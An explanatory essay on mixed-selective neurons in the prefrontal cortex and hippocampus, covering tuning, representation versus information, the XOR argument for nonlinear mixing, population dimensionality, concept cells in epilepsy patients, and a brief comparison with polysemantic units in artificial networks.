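# What mixed-selective neurons represent, and what this suggests about polysemantic features in artificial networks

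## What does it mean for a neuron to be selective, and to represent something?

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on two or more variables at once, such as the colour of a stimulus and the rule an animal is following. Such neurons are common in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that flexible behaviour depends on, and in the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that supports memory and navigation. Neuroscientists explain much of perception and behaviour by saying that neurons represent features of the world, such as the tilt of an edge, a face or a location. It seems fairly clear what feature a neuron represents if it responds to one kind of thing, but much less clear if it responds to several unrelated things.

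A neuron signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. The same stimulus rarely produces the same rate twice, so researchers average over many trials. Selectivity, or tuning, is how the firing rate changes with some variable, and a tuning curve plots that change. The classic example given in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to cats while recording from the primary visual cortex. Many neurons there changed their firing with the edge's position on the retina and its orientation, and the tuning curve for orientation was bell-shaped, with its peak at one angle. If the curve were flat, orientation could not be inferred from the neuron's firing. Even a well-tuned neuron leaves some ambiguity, because two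 edges tilted equally far from the peak in opposite directions produce the same rate. A second neuron with a different peak can distinguish them.

Experiments on higher brain areas usually vary several things together. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, describe a typical design. On each trial an animal hears a noisy tone whose pitch determines whether it should go left or right. Correct choices to the left earn more during some parts of the session, and correct choices to the right earn more during others. Each combination of pitch, noise level and reward context is one condition, and the researcher compares a neuron's average firing rate across the conditions. A common tool is regression, which predicts the rate from the variables. A variable counts as affecting the cell if it explains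 some of the variation in firing that the other variables leave unexplained. Burnston (2020), in *Contents, vehicles, and complex data analysis in neuroscience*, notes that researchers often go further and treat the cell as representing whichever variable explains the most variation.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Suppose A is 1 when a stimulus is red and 0 when it is green, and B is 1 under one rule and 0 under another. Here are the firing rates of three invented cells, in spikes per second.

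| Cell | Rate | A=0, B=0 | A=1, B=0 | A=0, B=1 | A=1, B=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 + 10A | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Linear mixed | 5 + 10A + 5B | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 + 15AB | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

A neuron has pure selectivity if its firing depends on only one of the variables tested. It has linear mixed selectivity if its firing depends on two or more and their effects add. In the middle row, red adds 10 spikes per second whatever the rule, and the rule adds 5 whatever the colour. A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity if the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. In the bottom row, red makes no difference under one rule but changes the rate by 15 under the other. Statisticians call this an interaction. It can be measured as the sum of the rates in the two outer columns minus the sum in the two inner ones, which is 0 for the pure and linear cells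 and 15 for the nonlinear one.

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) add two conditions in *Mixed selectivity*. The variables must be statistically independent, because if red stimuli appeared only under one rule, nobody could tell an effect of colour from an effect of the rule. The neuron must also respond consistently to each combination, which rules out noise. They also show that the distinction can arise in a simple neuron with two inputs, one carrying a cue and the other carrying the context. The neuron sums the two currents and fires once the sum passes a threshold. If each current passes the threshold by itself, the neuron responds somewhat to either and most to both, so its selectivity is linear and mixed. If the currents pass the threshold only together, the neuron responds only to the conjunction, as in the bottom row of the table.

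Tye and colleagues use the example of a mouse that finds an unfamiliar berry to illustrate why an animal would need mixed selectivity. On its own, the mouse may leave the berry because it could be poisonous, but it may eat it after smelling the same kind of berry on another mouse's breath. The berry is the same in both contexts, so some neurons must respond to it differently for the mouse to behave differently. Nonlinear mixing also has computational benefits for downstream cells. Tye and colleagues consider pure selectivity "more of an exception than the rule" in the cortex, and place it mostly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave.

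Whether a cell counts as "pure" always depends on the experiment, though. A researcher who recorded the nonlinear cell in the table while keeping B at 1 would find rates of 5 and 20, and would report that the cell is tuned to colour. With B at 0, the researcher would find no tuning.

### Carrying information and representing

Tuning shows that a neuron carries information. The mutual information between a variable and a response measures, in bits, how much knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the variable. If the four conditions in the table are equally frequent and the cells have no noise, the pure cell carries 1 bit about A, the maximum for a variable with two equally likely values, and nothing about B. The linear cell carries 1 bit about each, because its four rates all differ. The nonlinear cell carries about 0.31 bits about each. A rate of 20 means the stimulus is red, but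 a rate of 5 still leaves a one in three chance that it is red. The same cell carries about 0.81 bits about whether A and B are both 1, which can be read from its rate with certainty.

So one cell can carry information about colour, about the rule and about their conjunction, and the measure doesn't single out any of them as what the cell is about, which the concept of representation is supposed to do. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, from the content, which is what the state represents. Hacohen and Vishne (2024), in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, give the example of a fuel gauge, where the needle's position is the vehicle and the amount of fuel in the tank is the content.

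If something can represent, it can also misrepresent. When a fuel gauge sticks at "full" while the tank empties, it misrepresents the fuel level. Likewise, a neuron that represented the colour red would be in error whenever it fired strongly with nothing red present. Correlation alone doesn't allow for this kind of error, because a correlation can be strong or weak but not mistaken. So anyone who says that a neuron represents red, and means more than that its firing correlates with red, needs to explain which strong responses are correct and which are errors.

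Representing something differs from carrying information about it, and either can occur largely without the other. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who knows little about trees, who may represent a tree as a beech and often be wrong. That person's brain state carries rather little information about the tree's species. They also describe the reverse case, in which a person is deciding whether an apple is ripe enough to eat, and a brain area picks up activity from a neighbouring area involved in the decision but plays no part in it. A researcher could read the apple's ripeness from the uninvolved area, though the person's brain doesn't use the information there. Pohl and colleagues therefore expect a representation to be "functional", meaning that later processes rely on the information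 it carries.

Hacohen and Vishne report that practically all theories of representation agree that a neural state must correspond systematically to a feature of the world in order to represent it, and that this correspondence is not enough. The theories disagree about what else is needed. Some add a biological function, an effect on other parts of the brain, or a similarity of structure between the neural states and the things they represent. Others hold that the answer depends partly on what the researchers are trying to explain. Shea, in *Naturalising Representational Content*, separates the question of what makes something a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content. This distinction is also useful for mixed-selective neurons, because someone could be confident that a prefrontal neuron represents something without knowing what it represents.

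### Populations, coding dimensions and readouts

The vehicle also need not be a single neuron. Burnston's list of proposed vehicles includes individual spike trains, patterns across populations of neurons, and the summed electrical activity of a patch of tissue.

Neuroscientists describe a population's activity using a state space, an abstract space with one axis per neuron. The firing rates of all the neurons at one moment give one point in this space. The three cells in the table make a space with three axes. A green stimulus under the first rule (both variables at 0) puts the population at the point (5, 5, 5), and a red stimulus under the other rule puts it at (15, 20, 20). The state space for a real recording may have hundreds of axes.

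A coding dimension is a direction in this space along which activity varies systematically with one variable. It need not run along the axis of any one neuron. Hacohen and Vishne give a small example with two cells and two features of the world, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

The two cells' activities together determine both X and Y, since n₁ + n₂ = X and n₁ − n₂ = Y, but neither cell's activity alone determines X or Y. The direction (1, 1) is the coding dimension for X, and (1, −1) is the coding dimension for Y. These directions are at right angles, so the population's activity can change along one without changing along the other.

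A readout is a rule for extracting a variable from a population. Often it is a weighted sum, which a downstream neuron can compute through the strengths of its connections and then compare with a threshold. In the table, the rate of the linear mixed cell minus that of the pure cell is a readout for B. The difference is 0 in both conditions where B is 0 and 5 in both where B is 1, although neither cell is tuned to B alone. Experimenters construct a readout by using a decoder, a program that learns suitable weights from recorded trials. A successful decoder shows that the population carries the information, but not that any neuron uses it. For example, a decoder would easily succeed on the idle area in the apple example.

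### One cell, several unrelated variables

Suppose a prefrontal cell fires faster for red stimuli, for a certain rule and for an expected reward. It might represent just one of these, and someone following the habit Burnston describes would pick the one that explains most of the firing. It might represent their combination. Pohl and colleagues lean this way when they observe that a mixed-selective response is specific only to the combination of the features that drive it. The cell might also have several contents at once, or a single content of the form "red, or this rule, or a reward". Or it might represent nothing and just be one link in a causal chain.

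These answers differ on which responses count as errors. In Hacohen and Vishne's example, a state with the content "red or moving left" is correct when it occurs in response to something green that moves left, whereas a state with the content "red" would be mistaken. Similarly, the prefrontal cell might fire strongly at a green stimulus when its rule applies but no reward is expected. If the cell represents red, or the conjunction of all three features, it is in error. If it represents their disjunction, it is correct. If it has three separate contents, it is right about the rule and wrong about the colour and the reward. If it represents nothing, it can't be right or wrong. The recorded rates are identical in every case, so we need something besides the rates to choose between the answers.

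Doubts about neural representation extend well beyond mixed-selective neurons, so the suggestion that such a neuron represents nothing is less extreme than it may look. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report that the neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey think several researchers, including Pohl and colleagues in a 2024 paper, overstate how much the idea of neural representation explains and predicts. If they are right about neurons in general, a neuron with no obvious content is unlikely to be an exception.

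Some cells respond to many cues for one thing. The best known are concept cells, neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to pictures, written names and other cues for one person or thing. A person's photograph and written name look nothing alike, but a single variable, the person's identity, could account for the responses to both. Pohl and colleagues call this invariance, meaning that once the feature of interest is fixed, other differences between the stimuli don't change the response. Concept cells therefore differ from a cell that responds to red, a rule and a reward, which have no such common factor.

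The line between mixed and pure selectivity is not always sharp. Tye and colleagues give the example of a linear mixed cell that responds to both written praise in an email and spoken praise, but this cell could also be described as responding simply to praise. One could test this by delivering both kinds of praise together. A cell that adds its inputs should fire more for both than for either alone, whereas a cell that registers only whether there is praise should not.

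Artificial neural networks, which are computer models built from simple connected units, raise a similar puzzle. A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated properties of its inputs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Whether properties count as unrelated depends on the observer's categories. In an example from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the observer thinks in terms of mammals, and two if the observer thinks in terms of species.

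Polysemanticity resembles mixed selectivity, and some researchers on artificial networks have borrowed the neuroscientists' term. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), for example, refers to the "mixed selectivity" of polysemantic neurons. Units in these networks typically sum their inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the sum, and Tye and colleagues say that mixed selectivity is almost unavoidable in such a unit when its inputs carry different signals. They trace the idea back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning network whose middle layer had random connections to its inputs, so neuroscience has also drawn on work on artificial networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms, however. It uses "mixed selectivity" for combinations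 of the variables in a task and "polysemanticity" for unrelated properties of the input. Polysemanticity in this sense has several possible causes, including superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

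## Why do prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of variables?

Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled neurons in its prefrontal cortex. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that if each neuron had only one job, the region would run out of neurons after the monkey had learned two or three tasks. They conclude that many of these neurons do more than one thing, and behave in different contexts as if they belonged to different groups. This explains why a neuron might serve several tasks, but not why it should combine variables within a single task, like the invented cell that responded to red only under one rule. The usual answer is that such a cell lets downstream neurons compute things they couldn't compute from cells that each respond to a single variable.

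### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose a monkey learns that picture P goes with picture P′, and Q with Q′. It then sees either P or Q and either P′ or Q′, and should respond only if the two go together. Let X be 0 for P and 1 for Q, and let Y be 0 for P′ and 1 for Q′. The monkey should hold back when exactly one of X and Y is 1, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of X and Y.

A downstream neuron that receives X and Y from two pure cells can compare a weighted sum, wX + vY, with a threshold. No choice of weights lets it separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. The sum is 0 and w + v for the two matching pairs, and w and v for the two mismatched ones. Both sets of values add up to w + v, so no threshold can have both values of one set above it and both values of the other below it. Linear mixed cells don't help, because any weighted sum of their responses is another weighted sum of X and Y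 plus a constant.

A cell that carries the product XY solves the problem. The last column of this table is the XOR of X and Y.

| Pictures | X | Y | XY | X + Y | X + Y − 2XY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, P′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, P′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P, Q′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q, Q′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Together, the pure, linear and nonlinear cells from the previous section can also distinguish red under the first rule and green under the second from the other two conditions. Six times the linear cell's rate, minus 3 times the pure cell's rate, minus 4 times the nonlinear cell's rate, plus 5, equals 30 in those two conditions and 0 in the others.

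With X and Y alone, the four conditions lie at the corners of a square, and no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, as XOR requires. The XY cell adds a third axis and lifts one corner out of the plane. The four points then form a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any subset of them from the rest. Of the 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to four conditions, a threshold on a weighted sum of X and Y can produce 14, and adding XY makes all 16 available. The cell's response needn't be the exact product, since any response with an interaction between X and Y also keeps the four points from lying in one plane.

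### A memory task with 24 conditions

Rigotti, Barak, Warden and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in real neurons. They analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys trained to remember the order of two objects. On each trial, the monkey saw the objects one at a time, with a delay after each. In the recognition version, it then saw another sequence and had to indicate whether the two sequences matched. In the recall version, it saw several objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The two objects were always different and came from a set of four, which gives 12 sequences and, with two versions of the task, 24 conditions.

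Many cells responded to mixtures of the task version, the first object and the second object, and the mixtures varied from cell to cell. To test whether the population depended on cells with a simple preference, Rigotti and colleagues removed those preferences from the data. For example, if a cell fired more on average in recall than in recognition, they altered its spike counts until the two averages were equal. Differences between particular combinations remained, so the cell might still fire more in recall for one sequence and less for another. A decoder could still identify the task version and the objects from the altered data. It was less accurate for a given number of cells, but improved as the researchers added more. So a population can carry information about a variable even if no cell has an overall preference for that variable.

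Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of the population's responses, meaning the number of independent directions they span, by counting the classifications that a linear readout could produce from them. A classification assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the task's 24 conditions, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible classifications. The number that a linear readout can produce grows roughly exponentially with the dimensionality. Any number of cells whose responses are sums of separate effects can span at most 8 dimensions in this task: one for a constant, one for the task version, three for the first object and three for the second. The estimate for the recorded neurons was close to the maximum of 24.

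The dimensionality of the neural responses fell when the monkeys made errors. A decoder could still identify the objects about as well as on correct trials, so the monkeys hadn't simply forgotten what they had seen. Rigotti and colleagues traced the fall to the nonlinear part of the responses. This suggests the monkeys relied on the nonlinear mixtures to choose correctly, though lapses of attention could instead have disturbed both the mixtures and the choices.

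*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice navigating by two visual cues, whose XOR determined the rewarded direction. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the XOR on error trials than on correct ones. The comparison used trials with identical cues, so what the mice saw can't explain the difference.

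Other recordings give less support. For *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022), Dang, Li and colleagues trained two monkeys to compare the locations of two stimuli shown one after the other. They tested whether each cell's location preference differed between the first and second presentations. It did in only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal ones (4.4%). Their test had a 5% threshold, so chance alone could produce about as many cells as they found in the parietal cortex. They also found no appreciable difference in nonlinear mixing between correct and error trials. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, because many interactions too weak to detect in single cells can still add dimensions to a population's activity. But as Dang and colleagues point out, nobody has shown that every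 complex task requires nonlinear mixing.

### What the advantage explains

The XOR argument gives a reason for having cells that mix variables nonlinearly, but it is little help in working out what those cells represent. In the picture task, the XY cell responds to Q followed by Q′. The readout could work equally well with a cell that responded only to P followed by Q′, or with one that responded irregularly to all four pairs, provided X and Y interacted in its response. The downstream neuron sums its inputs, and the cell's firing corrects the terms for X and Y. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that the XY cell represents the conjunction "Q and then Q′", that only the population represents anything, or that the cell is merely a useful part of the wiring.

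The fall in dimensionality on error trials bears on whether the brain uses the information, which Pohl and colleagues require of a representation. But dimensionality is a property of the population, so the fall doesn't identify any one cell's response as mistaken. An account of what that cell represents would have to do so.

Another proposed benefit, besides flexibility, is reliability. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) argues that nonlinear mixing protects information from noise, even when a downstream neuron only needs to identify the stimulus. For example, suppose four pure cells each respond to one value of one of two binary variables. Two of them fire in any condition, at 10 spikes per second each, so two conditions that differ in one variable are about 14 units apart in state space. Now suppose four conjunctive cells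 each respond to one combination. Only one fires at a time, so it can fire at 20 spikes per second without raising the total number of spikes, and any two conditions are about 28 units apart. If the noise is the same, a readout will confuse them less often. The drawback is that a population with one cell per combination grows quickly as variables are added. Three binary variables would need eight conjunctive cells but only six pure ones.

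Mixing may also need no special explanation. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, note that random connections followed by a nonlinear response are enough to produce high-dimensional activity. A cortex with fairly disordered wiring would therefore contain many mixed cells from the start, whether or not they were useful for any task. The computational benefits could then explain why learning or evolution preserved the mixing, but not how any particular cell came to respond to its combination of variables.

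### Do cells with similar mixtures form groups?

Even if most neurons are mixed, they might come in a few types. All the neurons of one type might respond to the same mixture of reward and choice, for example. Researchers call such a population categorical, and Kaufman and colleagues contrast it with "category-free" mixed selectivity, in which the mixtures vary without forming groups. The difference matters for what the neurons represent, because cells that share a response profile are more likely to have a function that a researcher could name.

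Two studies of rats came to opposite conclusions about whether neurons form distinct groups according to what they respond to. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, trained rats to judge whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow. The activity of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex varied with the rat's choice and with the sense involved, and neighbouring response profiles were no more similar than random mixing would produce. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area just above the eyes, while rats made choices based on odours and expected rewards. They found distinct groups of neurons, and each group's profile matched a quantity in a model of the rats'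 decisions, such as confidence. Neurons that projected to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, signalled the value of the choice. The studies examined different areas during different tasks, so both could be correct.

In *Rarely categorical and highly separable* (*Nature*, July 2026), Posani and colleagues compared 43 regions of the mouse cortex during one task, using recordings of over 14,000 units. The mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The pattern appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others, so the mice could learn which side to expect.

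In the 2024 preprint, the researchers used regression to measure how strongly each of 13,733 neurons varied with eight variables, including the side of the pattern, its contrast, the block, and the mouse's choice and whisker movements. Each neuron became a point in a space with eight axes. An algorithm then divided each region's neurons into clusters, and the researchers scored how much closer each neuron was to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. Any elongated cloud of points scores fairly well when divided this way, even if it contains no real groups, so the researchers compared each region's score with the scores of artificial clouds that had no groups but had the same average, overall shape and number of points.

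Only three regions scored significantly better than their artificial counterparts: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and the upper-limb part of the primary somatosensory area. Even there, the clusters were not well separated, and they typically depended on several kinds of variable. In the primary visual area, these included whisker movement and the mouse's choice as well as contrast. So neurons can form clusters even when they respond to several kinds of variable. Clustering weakened from sensory towards cognitive areas. It sometimes reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from several regions, because neighbouring regions specialise to different degrees in different variables.

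Posani and colleagues also worked out how clustering limits dimensionality. If every neuron in a cluster responded identically, the cluster would act like one large neuron, and k clusters could span only k dimensions. For less perfect clusters, they derived an upper limit on the participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality that is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and n when it is spread evenly over n directions:

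PRmax = M·k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

Here M is the number of conditions that the region distinguishes, k is the number of clusters, and σ measures how much the neurons within a cluster differ. With 16 conditions and four clusters, the limit is about 3 if σ is 0 and about 7.8 if σ is 1. The participation ratio rose towards the cognitive areas, as the formula would predict from their weaker clustering. But in almost all regions, a linear readout could learn more than 90% of the ways of splitting the region's distinguishable conditions into two groups, so the regions hardly differed by this measure.

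In a release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Stefano Fusi, one of the senior authors, calls specialised neurons "the exceptions". According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the disagreement may arise because many studies that found specialised cells lowered a single electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter neurons with more varied responses.

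The finding is limited because the test required at least 50 sufficiently responsive neurons per region, so it covered no more than about 20 of the 43 regions in the preprint. A region that isn't significantly more clustered than the artificial data may still contain small groups of neurons, or groups that the eight variables don't separate. The test found no significant clusters in the part of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex it covered, but the mice weren't making the same kind of decision as Hirokawa's rats. Fusi says the team wants to examine whether neurons are more specialised in other tasks. The trend across areas may not be general either. In monkeys that had learned to sort shapes, colours and directions of motion into categories, dimensionality fell towards the prefrontal cortex.

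### Mixing as a stage of learning

High-dimensional activity lets a readout learn almost any classification, but what it learns in one situation may not transfer to another. The invented nonlinear cell distinguishes red from green under only one rule, so a readout trained to detect red from it under that rule would fail under the other. A readout trained on the pure cell would work under both. Activity with more dimensions therefore allows finer discrimination but tends to generalise less well.

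The trade-off isn't absolute. *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi et al., 2020) reports recordings from monkeys that had to work out which of two unmarked contexts they were in. The same pictures required different responses in each context. A decoder that learned to identify the context from some pictures could identify it from others, yet the activity still allowed most of the possible classifications. This can happen if the conditions form a nearly regular shape, like the square above, with small distortions that lift the corners out of the plane. The regular part supports generalisation, and the distortions, if they are large compared with the noise, make the remaining classifications possible.

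Experience can also change where a population falls on this trade-off. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two monkeys, starting on the first day of a new task. On each trial the monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square led to a reward, as did green followed by a diamond, but the other two combinations did not. This is an XOR problem like the one with the pictures. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, but as they learned, they increasingly looked away early on trials that would bring no reward.

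Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons over several weeks and plotted each one in a space with axes for colour, shape and their XOR. They compared the resulting clouds of points with two models. In the random model, neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures of all three variables. In the minimal model, they respond strongly only to the XOR, the one variable needed to predict the reward. The researchers showed mathematically that the minimal model performs the task with the least total firing.

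Early in learning, the neurons fitted the random model, and a decoder could identify the colour, the shape and the XOR. By the last stage, the neurons had moved towards the minimal model. The decoder had become less accurate for colour and shape, but its accuracy for the XOR had not fallen. Average accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting the task's eight conditions into two equal groups had also fallen. A reanalysis of older recordings from four monkeys, made before and after they learned to match shapes, showed a similar shift.

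The XOR signal might have been the expectation of a reward. The second experiment addressed this by adding two new colours, pink and khaki, that played the same roles as blue and green. The researchers looked at activity after the colour appeared but before the shape, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming. At first, neurons that distinguished blue from green tended not to distinguish pink from khaki in the same way (the correlation between the two preferences was −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other. The neurons first distinguished mainly between old and new colours, then for a while resembled the random model again, and later moved towards responding to each colour's role.

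These results suggest that the mixture of variables a cell responds to can depend on how far the animal has got in learning the task. Recordings from the first week might show cells with irregular responses to colour, shape and their interaction, while recordings from a month later might show cells that track the XOR. To explain what such cells represent, a researcher would need to say whether their content changed during learning or whether the early responses had no settled content.

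The later cells still combined colour and shape. A neuron that responds to the XOR has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, and it counts as selective for a single variable only because the researchers included the XOR as one. Learning made the mixing more orderly and aligned it with what mattered for the reward. Wójcik and colleagues moved their electrodes before every session to reach new neurons, so they observed a change in the population but did not follow any individual cell through it.

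Learning does not always reduce mixing. Dang and colleagues found that nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex increased within a single session as their monkeys improved. Wójcik and colleagues found a decrease over weeks rather than hours, so the two findings may describe different phases of learning. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that how the animals are trained also matters. Their monkeys met the whole task at once, and the width of the shapes was always irrelevant, whereas many other studies teach a task in parts or make the same information relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others. They expect high-dimensional activity to persist in animals that must keep switching between conflicting tasks.

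## Does a concept cell stand for one person?

Concept cells seem easier to interpret than mixed-selective prefrontal neurons, but a cell that responds to both a photograph of an actress and her printed name does not necessarily represent only her. Some concept cells also respond to other people and things, and researchers can test each cell on only a tiny share of what the patient knows.

### Recording single neurons in patients

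Most recordings of single neurons in people come from patients with epilepsy. Drugs fail to control the seizures in about 25% of people with the condition (Rey, 2014). Surgeons can sometimes help by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings don't show where that is, they may implant electrodes deep in the brain and wait for seizures, typically for 7 to 10 days. Fine wires at the electrode tips pick up spikes from nearby neurons, so patients can take part in experiments during the wait. Doctors choose the electrode sites for clinical reasons. They often choose the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, because some forms of epilepsy involve this region.

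One wire can pick up spikes from several neurons at once, and software sorts the spikes by shape. Researchers call each sorted group a single unit if its spikes seem to come from one neuron, and a multi-unit if they may come from several.

For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units, 343 of them single units, from eight patients. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. For each person or thing that triggered a response, the researchers gathered three to eight pictures that varied in features such as clothing and viewpoint, and showed them in a second session soon afterwards. A unit counted as responding if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its baseline and included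 at least two spikes.

By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one were invariant, meaning they responded more consistently to different pictures of one thing than to random sets of pictures. Of these, 38 responded this way to a person, six to a landmark, five to a kind of animal and two to a food.

The best-known unit, in one patient's hippocampus, responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, firing nearly five spikes within about a third of a second. It was almost silent for the other 80 pictures, including some of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the printed words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of Catwoman that weren't of Berry.

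Responses to names were rarer than these examples suggest. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person or thing and its written name, but to no other name. In *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), Quian Quiroga's group added spoken names and found units that responded to one person in pictures, print and speech. One unit responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. Such responses could develop within a day or two. They can also extend to smell. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to the smell of banana, a picture of one and the written word.

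### Responses to related people and things

The Winfrey unit also fired, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, according to the original paper as quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston unit responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *A theory of the brain* lists a neuron that fired to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmark, and one that fired to a spider and a snake but to no other animal. In the odour recordings, a neuron that responded to the smell, picture and name of liquorice also responded to the smell of anise, which liquorice sweets contain.

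These pairings are probably not accidental. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, measured how closely people and places were associated, using the patients' own scores and a measure based on the web. When a neuron responded to more than one person or place, the ones it responded to were typically related.

Association may not be the only reason a cell responds to two people. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, argue that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus encode a face's identity through its visual features. If so, a cell could respond to two faces because they look alike, though resemblance can't explain a response to a written name.

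### How many things does one cell respond to?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things a typical cell would respond to if researchers could test everything the patient knows. They treated each response as a yes or a no, and defined a neuron's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all stimuli that it responds to. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand, and the neuron responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density of a as

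f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ(1 − a)ˢ′, with s′ = S − s

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. The average of this distribution is (s + 1)/(S + 2). For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, that is about 2%, which would be 400 items for someone who knows 20,000. One cell's record therefore says very little about how selective the cell is.

Waydo and colleagues got a better estimate by extending the method to neurons recorded together, including those that responded to nothing. Across 1,425 units from 11 patients, they estimated that a unit responds to an average of 0.54% of stimuli. An adult may recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, so each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

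A cell that responds to many things could still appear highly selective in recordings. Suppose a cell responds to 100 of the 20,000 things a patient knows, and researchers show the patient 88 of the 20,000, chosen at random. There is about a 64% chance that the cell responds to none of them. If it does respond, there is about an 80% chance that it responds to only one, so it would probably look as if it had a single trigger.

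The estimate is rough, and it rises to 1.2% if a response needs to be only three standard deviations above the baseline. Waydo and colleagues think the true figure is more likely to be lower than higher, because electrodes miss silent neurons and researchers favour pictures that the patient knows well. But some recorded neurons may play no part in recognising objects, and leaving out half of the unresponsive ones raises the estimate to 0.9%. The model also predicted about 16 responsive units per session, twice as many as the researchers found, so the assumption that all neurons are equally selective is probably wrong. Some of the cells may also signal how recent or familiar a stimulus is, in which case each might respond to only a few of the hundreds of items that the memory system is currently tracking.

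### Grandmother cells

The idea that a neuron might represent one familiar person dates from the 1960s, when the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to a person's grandmother. Jerzy Konorski proposed similar "gnostic" cells at about the same time. A strict grandmother cell would respond to only one person or thing. At the opposite extreme, a large share of all neurons would help represent each person or thing, and no single cell would be very informative.

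*Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), by Quian Quiroga and his co-workers, places concept cells between these extremes. The 2005 paper gives three reasons for rejecting the strict view. First, some units responded to more than one person or object. Second, each session lasted only about half an hour and covered a tiny portion of the possible stimuli. Third, the researchers quickly found pictures that made cells respond, which would be very unlikely if each cell responded to only one of the thousands of things a patient knows. Waydo and colleagues' estimate also implies that a typical stimulus activates about five million of the roughly one billion neurons in the region.

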